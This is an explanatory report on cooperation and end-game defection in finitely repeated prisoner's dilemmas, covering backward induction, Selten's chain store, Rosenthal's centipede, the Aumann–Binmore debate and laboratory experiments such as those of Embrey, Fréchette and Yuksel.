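# Cooperation before the final round and end-game defection in repeated games

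## The repeated prisoner's dilemma and the question of the last round

People who deal with each other repeatedly often cooperate, even when either could gain by cheating on any one occasion. Game theorists study such dealings as repeated games, in which two players play the same simple game a number of times and see what the other did after each round. In experiments where both players know the number of rounds in advance, they typically cooperate for most of the game and then stop in the last round or the last few. Economists call this fall in cooperation the end-game effect.

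An unusually long experiment shows the pattern well. Mao, Dworkin and colleagues (2017), in *Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, paid people they had recruited online to play ten-round games on twenty weekdays. The 94 who completed it played about 375 games each, with a new random and anonymous partner every time. Cooperation stayed high through the early rounds of a game and dropped steeply at the end. Then, in the first round of the next game, it jumped back up. That recovery rules out the dullest explanation, which is that people get tired of cooperating or lose faith in it. Many of those who defected in round ten were cooperating again a moment later, with ten fresh rounds ahead of them. (Humans are not alone in this: Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*,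 found the same late drop in some language models told that the game lasts ten rounds.)

Standard game theory predicts no cooperation in any round if both players know which round is the last, so early cooperation needs explaining as much as late defection does.

### The game and its payoffs

Nearly all of this work uses the prisoner's dilemma. The mathematician Albert Tucker came up with the story behind the name for an audience of psychologists. A prosecutor holds two robbers in separate cells and offers each a lighter sentence for confessing. Each robber does better by confessing, whatever the other does, yet both serve more time if both confess than if both stay silent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) lists other situations that people have described this way, such as military spending by rival states and price-setting by two competing firms. In the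 general version, silence becomes "cooperate" and confession becomes "defect", and the two players choose at the same time.

The table gives the payoff to one player, who picks the row. The partner faces the same table.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 1 | −ℓ |
| **Player defects** | 1 + g | 0 |

Both g and ℓ are greater than zero. The temptation, g, is what a player gains by defecting instead of cooperating when the partner cooperates. The risk, ℓ, is what a player loses by cooperating when the partner defects, compared with the zero that both get when both defect. Theorists usually also assume that g is smaller than 1 + ℓ, because otherwise two players could earn more by taking turns exploiting each other than by cooperating in every round.

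Experimenters pay in points or money, of course, and each picks different amounts. To compare games across laboratories, Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, put them all on this one scale. Let T be the payoff for defecting on a cooperator, R the payoff when both cooperate, P the payoff when both defect, and S the payoff for cooperating with a defector. Subtract P from all four and divide by R − P. That gives

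g = (T − P)/(R − P) − 1 and ℓ = (P − S)/(R − P).

For example, Reuben and Suetens (2011), in *Revisiting strategic versus non-strategic cooperation*, ran a game at Tilburg University in which T, R, P and S were 33, 22, 15 and 10 points. Subtracting 15 leaves 18, 7, 0 and −5, and dividing by 7 gives about 2.57, 1, 0 and −0.71, so g is about 1.57 and ℓ about 0.71. Mao and colleagues used payoffs of 7, 5, 3 and 1 in their online game, which give g = 1 and ℓ = 1. On this scale, a player in the Tilburg game had more to gain by exploiting a cooperator, and less to lose by trusting a defector, than a player in the online game.

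The conversion shifts and rescales every payoff in the same way, so it does not change how two ways of playing a given game compare. But it removes information about the size of the stakes, so a game for pennies and a game for a month's wages can have the same g and ℓ.

### From one round to many

A single play of the table is the *stage game*. A complete repeated game against one partner is a *supergame*, and the number of rounds in it is the *horizon*, H. The number of rounds left, including the current one, is n. In a ten-round supergame, n is 10 in the first round and 1 in the last.

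When the stage game is played once, defecting is a *dominant action*, meaning that it gives a higher payoff whatever the partner does (1 + g instead of 1 if the partner cooperates, 0 instead of −ℓ if the partner defects). Mutual defection is the game's only *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of choices from which neither player can gain by changing alone. Both players would prefer mutual cooperation, which gives each 1 instead of 0, but either could then gain g by defecting.

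A strategy for a supergame specifies a move for every round after every possible history, so players can choose strategies that reward or punish earlier moves. The simplest strategy is to always defect. Three others are important throughout the subject.

A player using *grim trigger* cooperates until anyone defects and then defects for the rest of the game. This limits the risk of cooperating, since the player can suffer the loss ℓ only once, however long the game.

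A player using *tit-for-tat* cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move, so punishment lasts only as long as the partner's defection. Tit-for-tat became famous when it won two computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod organised.

A player using a *threshold strategy* cooperates until a chosen round, which Embrey and colleagues call m, and defects from that round on. If the partner defects before round m, the player defects in every round after that. The strategy amounts to always defecting when m = 1 and to grim trigger when m is larger than H, the number of rounds.

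Here is how the four plans play out over six rounds (C for cooperate, D for defect) against two partners whose moves are fixed in advance. One defects only in round 3, and the other always cooperates.

| Strategy | Partner plays C C D C C C | Partner plays C C C C C C |
|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | C C C D D D | C C C C C C |
| Tit-for-tat | C C C D C C | C C C C C C |
| Threshold, m = 5 | C C C D D D | C C C C D D |
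| Always defect | D D D D D D | D D D D D D |

Against the steady cooperator, all three cooperative players make the same moves in the first four rounds, so an observer could not tell which one is the threshold player, even though it planned its later defection before the game began.

The best round for such a player to start defecting depends on the partner. Suppose the partner in a ten-round game will cooperate through round 9 and defect in round 10. With the payoffs used by Mao and colleagues, a player who never defects first earns 5 points in each of nine rounds and 1 point in the last, for a total of 46. A player who also waits until round 10 to defect earns 48. One who defects in round 9 earns 5 points eight times, then 7, then 3, for a total of 50. Defecting any earlier gives up rounds of mutual cooperation and earns less. In the common notation the three totals are 9 − ℓ, 9 and 9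 + g, and the ranking is the same for any positive g and ℓ. Embrey and colleagues state the general result that the best reply to a threshold of m is a threshold of m − 1, which means starting to defect one round before the partner.

A pair of plans for the supergame is a Nash equilibrium if each is a best reply to the other. This tests the plans only along the path the players actually follow, so a plan can pass even if it contains threats or promises that the player would not carry out if the situation arose. In 1975 the economist Reinhard Selten defended a stricter standard, *subgame perfection*, which requires each plan to be a best reply to the other from every point in the game onward, whatever has happened before. A partner then has reason to believe the plan's threats and promises, because the player would carry them out if the time came.

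Suppose one player in a ten-round game promises to keep cooperating in the last round if her partner cooperates in the first nine. When round 10 arrives, her partner has no later round in which to punish her. Defecting gives her a higher payoff whatever her partner does, so if she cares only about her own total, she will break her promise. Subgame perfection therefore rules the promise out, and by backward induction (solving the game from its last round to its first) it also rules out cooperation in the earlier rounds.

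### The 1950 trial at RAND

The first experiment on the prisoner's dilemma took place in January 1950, before the game had that name. Melvin Dresher and Merrill Flood, mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, which did research for the American military, had two colleagues play the game one hundred times in a row for pennies. Roth (1993), in *On the Early History of Experimental Economics*, reproduces the payoffs, which differed between the players. The row player's T, R, P and S were 1, ½, 0 and −1 cents, which gives g = 1 and ℓ = 2. The column player's were 2, 1, ½ and −1 cents, which gives g = 2 and ℓ = 3.

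If both had defected in every round, Row would have earned nothing and Column 50 cents. If both had always cooperated, Row would have earned 50 cents and Column a dollar. Row earned 40 cents and Column 65 cents, far from the equilibrium but well short of full cooperation. Row cooperated 68 times and Column 78 times, according to Stanford University's *The Flood-Dresher Experiment*. Those counts and the earnings imply that both cooperated in 60 of the hundred rounds, both defected in 14, Row alone defected in 18, and Column alone defected in 8.

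The players kept running notes, which help explain the numbers. Row resented the smaller payoff and kept defecting to make up for it. Column retaliated on the next move and wrote "The stinker" in the log. Eventually they both cooperated in every round from 83 to 98. Then Row defected in round 99, and both defected in round 100. Row had been worrying about how to start defecting before Column did, which is the m − 1 calculation, though Row had no name for it.

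Dresher and Flood took the result as evidence against the idea that people play Nash equilibria, and thought a split-the-difference principle would describe such games better. John Nash disagreed in a comment that they printed with their report. He wrote that the hundred rounds were "one large multimove game" and that one could not treat them as a hundred separate tests. He then described what is now called grim trigger and observed that two players using it would be very nearly in equilibrium.

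The arithmetic supports Nash. If both players use grim trigger for a hundred rounds, the most either can gain by switching strategy is g, the extra payoff from defecting in round 100 alone. For Row, that was half a cent on top of the fifty cents earned by cooperating throughout. Nash expected people to play much as they would in a game with no fixed end, but with "a little flurry of aggressiveness at the end".

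Dresher and Flood kept their own interpretation. A single pair of players could hardly settle the question, but Nash's remark about the end of the game describes many later experiments rather well.

### Cooperation for the sake of later rounds

We can't tell from Column's last move alone why Column defected. Column may have always planned to defect in round 100, when Row could no longer retaliate. Or Column may have been willing to cooperate to the end with a partner who did the same, and defected only because Row had just defected.

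Reuben and Suetens distinguish people who cooperate only for the sake of later rounds, which they call strategic cooperation, from people who are willing to cooperate even when no rounds follow, as long as their partner cooperates too. This report uses the broader term *instrumental cooperation* for cooperation chosen for the future opportunities it preserves. While many rounds remain, both kinds of player have reason to cooperate with a partner who would punish defection, so a long run of cooperation is weak evidence of which kind a player is. Defection in the last round is not conclusive either, because a willing cooperator who expects the partner to defect may defect as well.

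Both kinds of player seem to exist. In the experiment by Mao and colleagues, roughly 40% of participants kept cooperating for as long as their partners did, week after week, and earned less as a result. Most of the others moved to threshold strategies.

It is also unclear when instrumental cooperation should end. Against a partner who will never defect first, each round of delay earns another payoff of 1, so a purely self-interested player should keep cooperating until the last round (n = 1). If the player expects the partner to defect at n = 3, it should defect at n = 4. When to stop therefore depends on what the player believes about the partner and whether it knows when the game will end. If an agent cooperates only for the sake of later rounds, two questions remain open: what its cooperation shows about it while those rounds remain, and how close the end must be before it stops.

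## Why a known last round undoes cooperation in theory

In a ten-round game, a self-interested player will defect in round 10 even if she has promised to cooperate. Her partner can foresee this in round 9, so he has no reason to cooperate then to keep her good will. In round 8, she can foresee that he will defect in round 9, so she has no reason to cooperate either. Game theorists repeat this reasoning back to round 1 and conclude that neither player ever cooperates.

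### The proof, step by step

Suppose two players will play the prisoner's dilemma exactly H times, and both are rational, meaning that each maximizes their own total payoff. Suppose too that these facts are *common knowledge*, so each player knows them, knows that the other knows them, and so on without end. Then in the only subgame perfect equilibrium, both players defect in every round, whatever happened earlier.

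The proof starts with the last round, n = 1. The current move cannot affect any later round, so the players face the stage game on its own. Defecting pays g more than cooperating if the partner cooperates and ℓ more if the partner defects, so both defect. This reasoning requires that the players know the round is the last, because otherwise they would also have to weigh the payoffs of a possible next round. It also requires that the stage game have a single equilibrium, so that the players cannot reward or punish earlier moves by changing how they play the last round.

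When n = 2, both players will defect in the next round and get 0, whatever they do in this one. A player's total for the two rounds is therefore this round's payoff. As before, defecting adds g or ℓ to it, so both defect. To reach this conclusion, each player had to predict the partner's last move, which required knowing that the partner is rational. The argument starts to use common knowledge of rationality here, and each further round requires another level of it.

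Suppose both players will defect in all of the last n − 1 rounds, whatever has happened before. With n rounds left, a player's remaining total is the current payoff plus zero from each later round, so defecting is again better by g or ℓ. Both players therefore defect in all of the last n rounds. This holds for n = 1, so it holds for n = 2, and so on up to n = H.

| Rounds left | What a rational player must know about the partner in order to defect |
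|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing |
| 2 | The partner is rational |
| 3 | The partner is rational, and knows that the player is rational |
| 4 | All of the above, and the partner knows that the player knows that the partner is rational |

In the first round of a ten-round game, the argument for defecting requires nine levels of knowledge about the players' rationality. Common knowledge of rationality provides every level, however many there are, so the argument holds for any known number of rounds. If mutual cooperation gives each player one point per round and mutual defection gives none, two players facing a million rounds defect in all of them and earn nothing, when they could have earned a million points each.

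Players also defect in every round under the weaker standard of Nash equilibrium, which allows empty threats, as Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) point out in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*. If a pair of plans leads to any cooperation, a player who cooperates in the last round where it occurs could instead defect in that round and every later one. That player gains g or ℓ at once and loses nothing later, because the original plans gave 0 in each later round and a player who always defects never gets less than 0. So the original plans were not in equilibrium. Equilibrium plans may still include cooperation after histories that never occur.

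### Selten's chain store

Selten, whose standard of subgame perfection the proof uses, did not expect sensible people to behave like this. He made the point with a different game in *The Chain Store Paradox* (Selten, 1974), a working paper that a journal published in 1978. In this game, a chain has branches in 20 towns, and one potential competitor in each town decides whether to open a rival shop. The competitors decide in turn, and each sees everything that has happened so far. If a competitor enters, the chain can either share the market or start a price war that hurts them both.

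| What happens in a town | Competitor gets | Chain gets |
|---|---|---|
| Competitor stays out | 1 | 5 |
| Competitor enters, chain shares the market | 2 | 2 |
| Competitor enters, chain starts a price war | 0 | 0 |

In town 20, the chain has no further competitors to deter, and a price war would reduce its payoff by 2, so it shares. Competitor 20 knows this and enters. A price war in town 19 would be just as pointless, since competitor 20 will enter regardless, so the chain shares there too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier town, so every competitor enters and the chain always shares, for a total payoff of 40.

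Most people who looked at the table would not follow the theoretical solution. Suppose the chain's manager decides to fight anyone who enters in the first 17 towns and to share in the last three. If all 17 competitors stay out, the chain earns 17 × 5 + 3 × 2 = 91. If ten of them enter, it earns 7 × 5 + 3 × 2 = 41. This policy earns more than the theoretical solution unless more than ten of the 17 enter.

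Selten accepted the induction argument as logically valid, but he saw a "disturbing disagreement" between it and plausible behaviour. He expected even well-informed players to ignore it. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, he thought players might cooperate because they come to care about something besides their payoffs as the game goes on. He found that sort of explanation less satisfactory for the chain store game.

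His own explanation was that people reach decisions at three levels. At the level of routine, they do what worked in similar cases before. At the level of imagination, they picture how a course of action would probably turn out. They analyse the whole problem explicitly only at the level of reasoning. The levels can give different answers, and people choose between them at the level of routine. So a manager could find no mistake in the induction and still start a price war, because it is easy to picture the later competitors being deterred.

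This may well be true of managers, but it doesn't solve the puzzle about perfectly rational players. Later economists assumed that the chain is rational but that its competitors suspect it might like price wars, which gives the chain a reputation to protect.

### Rosenthal's centipede

Rosenthal (1981), in *Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox*, traced the problem to the assumption that players can predict each other with certainty. He asked people to imagine choosing between a sure sum and a gamble on a stranger. If they gambled, the stranger would choose either nothing for both of them or one dollar for the stranger and a million for them. Any sensible stranger would take the dollar, yet people always told Rosenthal that they would settle for a sure sum of less than a million. He concluded that when the stakes are high enough, people do not treat the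 rationality of others as completely reliable.

He then showed the effect of a little doubt in a longer game, which economists now call the centipede. Two players take turns, and each can either stop the game or continue it at a small cost to themselves and a larger benefit to the other. Sugden's *Rational choice* (1991) gives a version with three moves. Player A can stop, in which case nobody gets anything, or pay £1 to a bank, which gives B £10. If A pays, B can stop, or pay £1 so that A gets £10. If B pays, A has one last choice of the same kind.

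| Where the game ends | A's total | B's total |
|---|---|---|
| A stops at the first move | 0 | 0 |
| B stops at the second move | −1 | 10 |
| A stops at the third move | 9 | 9 |
| A pays at the third move | 8 | 19 |

At the third move A gets £9 by stopping and £8 by paying, so he stops. B therefore expects £9 if she pays at the second move and £10 if she stops, so she stops. A would then lose £1 by paying at the first move, so he stops at once. Both end up with nothing, although two payments would have given them £9 each.

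Rosenthal used a longer centipede and still worked backwards, dropping only the assumption that players are certain to choose the better option. Suppose that a player picks the better of two options with probability 0.5 + 0.4D, up to a maximum of 1, where D is the difference in payoff between them. At the final move, stopping is better by 1, so the player stops with probability 0.9 and continues with probability 0.1. That chance of continuing makes it slightly more attractive to continue one move earlier. Stopping there is worth 8 and continuing is worth 7.3, so the probability of continuing rises to 0.22. One move before that, it is about 0.36. It keeps rising at earlier moves and reaches 1 before the calculation gets back to the first move.

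So the same procedure that led A to stop immediately now leads the first player to carry on. Rosenthal argued that the compounding will happen in many games if players think large mistakes less likely than small ones. In the chain store game, for example, a competitor in town 20 who is not quite sure that the chain will share has less to gain by entering, which gives the chain a reason to fight in town 19. Rosenthal didn't claim that his formula was realistic, and he admitted that it was hard to believe both players would take it for granted.

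The doubt grows with each step back from the last round, so premises that are nearly true can lead to the opposite of what would follow if they were exactly true.

### Relaxing the other assumptions

The proof depends on the stage game having only one equilibrium. Giving each player a third option, to walk out, in the prisoner's dilemma with g = 1 and ℓ = 1 shows how much this matters. The table gives the payoff to the player who picks the row.

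| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects | Partner walks out |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 1 | −1 | −3 |
| **Player defects** | 2 | 0 | −3 |
| **Player walks out** | −2 | −2 | −2 |

Mutual defection is still an equilibrium. But now both players walking out is also an equilibrium, because a player whose partner walks out gets −2 by walking out too and −3 by staying.

Suppose two players meet twice and both know that round 2 is the last. Each plans to cooperate in round 1, then to defect in round 2 if both cooperated and walk out otherwise. Both defecting and both walking out are equilibria of round 2, so neither player has a reason to depart from the plan in that round. If the other player follows the plan, cooperating in round 1 yields 1 in that round and 0 in the next, for a total of 1, while defecting yields 2 and then −2, for a total of 0. The plan is therefore subgame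 perfect, and both players cooperate in round 1 even though they know they will defect in round 2.

Benoit and Krishna (1985) proved in *Finitely Repeated Games* that, under weak conditions, a long enough game has a subgame perfect equilibrium with average payoffs as close as one likes to any the players could achieve in the stage game, provided each player gets at least as much as the others could hold that player down to. Benoît and Krishna (1996) explain the mechanism more clearly in *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games*. They divide a repeated game into a long opening and an end-game. Players can sustain cooperation in the opening if each player's payoff in the end-game can depend on how they behaved earlier, and the difference is large enough to outweigh the temptation to defect. This is possible if every player gets different payoffs in different equilibria of the stage game, because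 a longer end-game makes the threat larger.

Players may not carry out such threats if they can talk after a defection. In the example, after a defection in round 1, both would be better off ignoring it and defecting in round 2 than walking out. The theorem also doesn't support cooperation in the plain prisoner's dilemma, which has no second equilibrium to use as a threat. But it does show that a known last round rules out cooperation only if that round has only one equilibrium.

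In another approach, the economist Roy Radner assumed in 1980 that players are satisfied with any plan whose average payoff per round is within some small amount s of the best available. As in Nash's comment on the RAND trial, a player facing grim trigger can gain at most g, by defecting only in the last round. Averaged over H rounds, that gain is g/H per round. If H is at least g/s, the gain per round is no more than s, so two satisfied players using grim trigger can cooperate to the end. With g = 1 and s = 0.01, a hundred rounds are enough.

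The average conceals the incentive in round 100, where the player faces a single choice between 1 and 1 + g, and a gain of g is no longer small. Requiring players to be nearly optimal over the remaining rounds, at every point in the game, meets this objection. Suppose both plan to cooperate until k rounds are left and then defect. Defecting one round early gains g, spread over the k + 1 rounds that remain, so the plan holds if k + 1 is at least g/s. With g = 1 and s = 0.1, the players can cooperate until the last nine rounds, however long the game. This looks much more like the end-game effect, although the theory doesn't determine how large s should be. Benoît and Krishna fit Radner's idea into their own scheme by observing that players who accept near-optimal play have more than one acceptable way to finish the game, and so can threaten each other with a worse one.

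Counting down to the last round also takes memory, and the mathematician Abraham Neyman showed in 1985 that limiting memory can restore cooperation. A strategy can be modeled as a machine with a fixed number of internal states. Each state specifies one action, and the machine's current state and the partner's latest move determine its next state. Grim trigger needs two states. A machine that cooperates with a steady cooperator for nine rounds and defects in the tenth needs ten. It receives the same input every round, so if it returned to an earlier state before defecting, it would repeat the same loop and never defect.

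A machine with m states, facing a partner who cooperates until provoked, must therefore defect by round m or not at all. Against grim trigger, defecting by round m earns at most m + g, while steady cooperation earns H. So if neither player's machine can have more than H − g states, both playing grim trigger is an equilibrium. By Neyman's stronger theorem, even if the machines can have far more states than the game has rounds, a long enough game has equilibria in which both players earn close to 1 per round on average.

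A literal limit on memory is unlikely to explain what people do in short experiments, because almost everyone can keep count of ten rounds. It is a more plausible explanation for long games and simple decision rules.

All of these results assume that the last round is common knowledge. Other economists showed that cooperation can arise when players are unsure when the game will end, and Kreps and colleagues showed that it can arise when players think there is a small chance that their partner is playing tit-for-tat.

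### What to believe after an unexpected move

Philosophers and economists have argued since the 1980s about a further difficulty with the proof. According to the induction, two rational players defect in round 1. Suppose one of them cooperates instead. According to the proof, her partner should still defect in round 2, because she is rational and will defect for the rest of the game. But by the same proof, a rational player would not have cooperated in round 1, so it is unclear why he should keep assuming that she is rational.

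Sugden analyses his three-move centipede under the usual assumptions of game theory, which are that the players have common knowledge of the game's description, of the fact that each player maximises expected utility, and of every theorem that anyone can prove about the game. From these he derives, as above, that A stops at the first move. If stopping is rational, A must expect to do worse by paying, and that depends on what B would do if he paid. B would then be facing a move that she knew could not occur, and the assumptions provide no basis for predicting her response. Sugden concludes that theorists cannot assume common knowledge of rationality in every game.

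Sugden also considers a weaker assumption, that the players believe in each other's rationality rather than know it, since people can revise a belief when evidence contradicts it. Suppose both players start with this belief and hold it until something contradicts it. If A pays at the first move, B has to give up one of her beliefs. She might decide that A is irrational, or that A thinks she is. Let p be the probability she now gives to A paying again at the third move. If she pays, she expects 9(1 − p) + 19p, or 9 + 10p, and if she stops, she gets 10. So she pays whenever p is above one in ten. If A foresees this, he should pay at the first move, because he will end up with at least 8 instead of 0.

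The induction therefore works only if p is no more than 0.1. But p is a belief about how an irrational person behaves, and we cannot derive its proper value from any definition of rationality. Sugden objects that common belief in rationality includes an unstated assumption about irrational people.

He and the philosopher Philip Pettit had made a similar case against the induction in 1989. *Backwards induction in the centipede game* (1999) states the worry that a surprising first move may destroy the common belief in rationality, and "once that goes, the entire argument fails".

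Robert Aumann reached the opposite conclusion in *Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality* (1995). He proved that if common knowledge of rationality holds in a game of perfect information, where players move one at a time and see every earlier move, play follows the backward-induction path. The theorem therefore covers the centipede and chain-store games. It does not strictly cover the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where both players move at once, though the reasoning there is similar.

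His premises are strong. It must be common knowledge at the start that each player would choose rationally at all his decision points, including those he knows play will never reach. Knowledge here must be true, and no later event can overturn it. *Backward Induction* (2006) contrasts this with a model by Elchanan Ben-Porath, in which players are only certain of each other's rationality at the outset and a surprise can change their minds.

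Binmore, in *Backward Induction and Common Knowledge*, accepts that Aumann's conclusion follows from his premises but denies that it settles anything. He argues that rational players stay on the predicted path because of what they expect would happen if they left it. If a player did leave it, the others would have evidence that he is irrational, and they would be foolish to ignore it. Aumann had insisted that his theorem has no implications for what players would do off the path. Binmore replies that the theorem then cannot explain why staying on the path is rational.

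In *On the Centipede Game*, Aumann (1998) answered by removing the hypothetical moves from the proof, at least for the centipede. The paper assumes only that it is common knowledge at the start that players will choose rationally at the points play actually reaches. Suppose the latest point that play could reach under this assumption is not the first move. The player who moves just before it knows that the game will end at the next move, so he would do better by stopping now. Continuing would be irrational, which contradicts the assumption. The latest possible point must therefore be the first move, and the first player stops there. Much the same argument proves that no Nash equilibrium of the repeated prisoner's dilemma contains any cooperation. Aumann notes that this weaker assumption is not enough for games of perfect information in general.

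This answers the objection that the induction requires reasoning about impossible moves, but it doesn't help a player whose partner has just made a surprising move. Aumann's premises rule out such a move, so if it happens, at least one premise was false and the theorem doesn't establish what the player should do next. The disagreement is less about logic than about whether common knowledge of rationality could describe any pair of players who are still deciding what to do. Binmore himself partly accepted Aumann's position in *Interpreting Knowledge in the Backward Induction Problem* (2011), arguing that Aumann's claim is justifiable if "knowledge" is suitably reinterpreted.

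Others have tried to defend the induction with weaker premises. *Decision-making and the backward induction argument* does not require players to believe they will be rational in later rounds, only that they not believe they will be irrational. A player who has decided to defect may then presume that she will carry out her decision, unless something gives her reason to withdraw that presumption. This is enough to show that two initially rational players would decide to defect in every round. However, the result covers only what they decide at the start, and a partner's unexpected cooperation might make a player reconsider.

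In the last round of a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a self-interested player defects whatever she believes about her partner. With two rounds left, her choice can depend on those beliefs. If she thinks he will reward her cooperation in the final round, even though he would do better by defecting, she may have reason to cooperate now. Backward induction depends on more such beliefs the further the players are from the end.

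## What people do when they know the last round

People might reach the result of backward induction through practice, without working through the proof. Someone who cooperates in round 10 while her partner defects can defect in that round the next time she plays. Once most people do that, a player does better by defecting in round 9, and then in round 8. Economists call this shift toward earlier defection *unravelling*. Experimenters look for it by having the same people play many supergames, each with a new partner.

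### Learning to cooperate and then to defect

In one of these experiments, which Selten and Rolf Stoecker published in 1986, subjects played 25 supergames of ten rounds each. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel report in *Online Appendix for Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner’s Dilemma* that play settled into a pattern in which both players cooperate until one defects, and then both defect to the end. About 18% of play fitted this pattern in the first five supergames, and about 96% did in the last five.

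In Selten and Stoecker's experiment, subjects first learned to cooperate steadily and only later began trying to defect before their opponents did. The researchers estimated the round in which each subject intended to start defecting. The average fell steadily from 9.2 in the 13th supergame to 7.4 in the 25th. Alvin Roth, reviewing the experiment in 1988, wrote that in the later supergames "players learned about the dangers of not defecting first".

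Selten and Stoecker explained the change with a model in which players adjust their plans after looking back at the previous supergame. Suppose a player planned to defect in round 9. She would have done better to defect in round 7 if her partner defected in round 8, and in round 8 if her partner also defected in round 9. If her partner was still cooperating in round 9, she may have defected too soon. In the model, she moves her planned defection in the better direction with some probability and otherwise keeps her plan.

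A player can learn this way without thinking about how the partner reasons. But cooperation doesn't necessarily disappear in the model. When one player defects before the other, the one who defected first may wait longer next time while the other defects sooner, and these changes can cancel out. Selten and Stoecker took no position on whether more practice would have led to complete defection.

When one player defects first, nobody sees when the other intended to. Selten and Stoecker had to infer the intended round from that player's written comments and stated expectations. They could do this for only some subjects in each supergame, and the group changed from one supergame to the next, although it included almost everyone by the end. Embrey and colleagues point out that some of the fall in the intended round of defection from 9.2 to 7.4 may reflect the change in who was counted.

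### Experiments that found the opposite

Later experiments seemed to contradict Selten and Stoecker. In ten-round games run by James Andreoni and John Miller, for example, the average round of first defection rose from below 2 to above 5 with practice, whereas learning backward induction should have made people defect earlier.

Embrey and colleagues found seven published experiments in which people played a finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma more than once, and obtained the original data for five of them, with a total of 340 subjects. The five experiments were by Andreoni and Miller, Pedro Dal Bó, Daniel Friedman and Ryan Oprea, Yoella Bereby-Meyer and Roth, and Russell Cooper and three colleagues. The table gives the average round of first defection in the first and last supergames, or the range of averages if an experiment used several sets of payoffs. A supergame without any defection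 is counted as if the first defection came one round after the end.

| Experiment | Subjects | Rounds | Supergames | First supergame | Last supergame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dal Bó | 192 | 4 | 5 to 10 | 1.8 to 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Friedman and Oprea | 30 | 8 | 8 for each set of payoffs | 2.3 to 3.1 | 3.5 to 6.1 |
| Andreoni and Miller | 14 | 10 | 20 | 1.5 | 5.5 |
| Bereby-Meyer and Roth | 74 | 10 | 20 | 3.2 | 7.4 |
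| Cooper and colleagues | 30 | 10 | 2 | 4.6 | 5.5 |

With practice, people defected earlier in the four-round games and later in all the longer ones. But the experiments also differed in payoffs and procedures, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of length. No experiment had people play more than twenty supergames with the same payoffs and length.

### Measuring the risk of cooperating

Many researchers had assumed that people cooperate more in longer games because it is hard to reason back through so many rounds. Embrey and colleagues suggested another explanation. If the payoffs in each round stay the same, a longer game makes mutual cooperation more valuable without making it riskier. A player using grim trigger stops cooperating once the other player defects, and so loses ℓ at most once.

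Suppose a player can choose only between grim trigger and always defecting, and believes the partner has made the same choice. The table shows the player's total payoff over H rounds.

| | Partner uses grim trigger | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player uses grim trigger** | H | −ℓ |
| **Player always defects** | 1 + g | 0 |

Let p be the probability that the partner uses grim trigger. The player then expects pH − (1 − p)ℓ from grim trigger and p(1 + g) from always defecting. These are equal when

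p = ℓ / ((H − 1) + ℓ − g).

This is how confident a player must be in the partner before cooperating is worth the risk. Embrey and colleagues call it the size of the basin of attraction of always defecting, a term from the study of games with no fixed end. This report uses the shorter term "riskiness". Riskiness rises with g and ℓ and falls with H. In the ten-round online game of Mao and colleagues, where g and ℓ are both 1, it is only 1/9 (about 0.11).

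Riskiness roughly summarizes the choice in round 1 but does not identify the best strategy. Against grim trigger, defecting only in the last round still beats both options.

In the data from the five earlier experiments, people cooperated less in the first round when riskiness was higher. Once Embrey and colleagues took riskiness into account, the number of rounds had no clear effect. But the longer games were mostly also the less risky ones, so the two effects are hard to separate. With only five studies to compare, a statistical method designed for so few gave a p-value of 0.10 for riskiness, which most economists would treat as weak evidence.

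### Easy and difficult games

Embrey and colleagues therefore ran an experiment that varied length and riskiness independently. They assigned 212 New York University students to games of four or eight rounds with easy or difficult payoffs. In both the easy and difficult games, mutual cooperation paid 51 points each and mutual defection paid 39. In the easy game, a player got 63 for defecting on a cooperator and 22 for cooperating with a defector. In the difficult game, these payoffs were 87 and 5. Each student played only one of the four combinations, for 20 or 30 supergames, and knew the number of rounds from the start.

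In the common notation, the easy game has g = 1 and ℓ ≈ 1.42, and the difficult game has g = 3 and ℓ ≈ 2.83. The riskiness of the two middle cases is

- four rounds, easy: 1.42 / (3 + 1.42 − 1) ≈ 0.41
- eight rounds, difficult: 2.83 / (7 + 2.83 − 3) ≈ 0.41

Without rounding, both figures are 17/41. (The paper gives g as 2.5 for the difficult game in one place, which would make the second figure 0.39, but the payoffs give 3.) If people cooperate in long games because they can't reason back far enough from the last round, they should cooperate more in the eight-round difficult game than in the four-round easy one. If they respond to riskiness, first-round cooperation should be about the same in both games.

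The next table compares the first 15 supergames with the later ones.

| Game | Riskiness | First-round cooperation | Last-round cooperation | Average round of first defection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult, 4 rounds | 1.00 | 29.1% → 19.5% | 4.1% → 3.2% | 1.5 → 1.3 |
| Difficult, 8 rounds | 0.41 | 49.3% → 57.1% | 7.9% → 4.0% | 2.8 → 3.1 |
| Easy, 4 rounds | 0.41 | 49.0% → 45.2% | 10.4% → 3.8% | 1.9 → 1.7 |
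| Easy, 8 rounds | 0.19 | 79.7% → 88.2% | 9.0% → 3.0% | 5.3 → 5.3 |

First-round cooperation started out almost identical in the two middle games, and the 12-percentage-point gap that developed later was not statistically significant. The gap is in the direction the older explanation predicts, and with only three sessions of each game, the experiment cannot rule out that length alone has a moderate effect. But any such effect is much smaller than the 69-point difference between the safest and riskiest games in the later supergames.

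A riskiness of 1.00 means that a player in the four-round difficult game has nothing to gain from grim trigger, even if the partner is certain to use it too. Cooperating for all four rounds earns 4, the same as defecting on a cooperator once and then getting nothing. Almost half of the students still cooperated in the first round of their first supergame, but only 15% did so in their thirtieth.

By the end of the experiment, nearly 90% of students in the eight-round easy game cooperated in the first round, and hardly any cooperated in the last. They had learned to cooperate early and defect late, a pattern that an average cooperation rate across all rounds can hide.

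### How practice hid the unravelling

Cooperation in the eight-round easy game unravelled as the students gained experience, even though the average round of first defection was 5.3 in both halves of the experiment. The average didn't change because cooperation broke down less often in round 1 but, when it survived round 1, broke down sooner than before. Excluding round 1, the most common round for a breakdown moved about one round earlier for every ten supergames.

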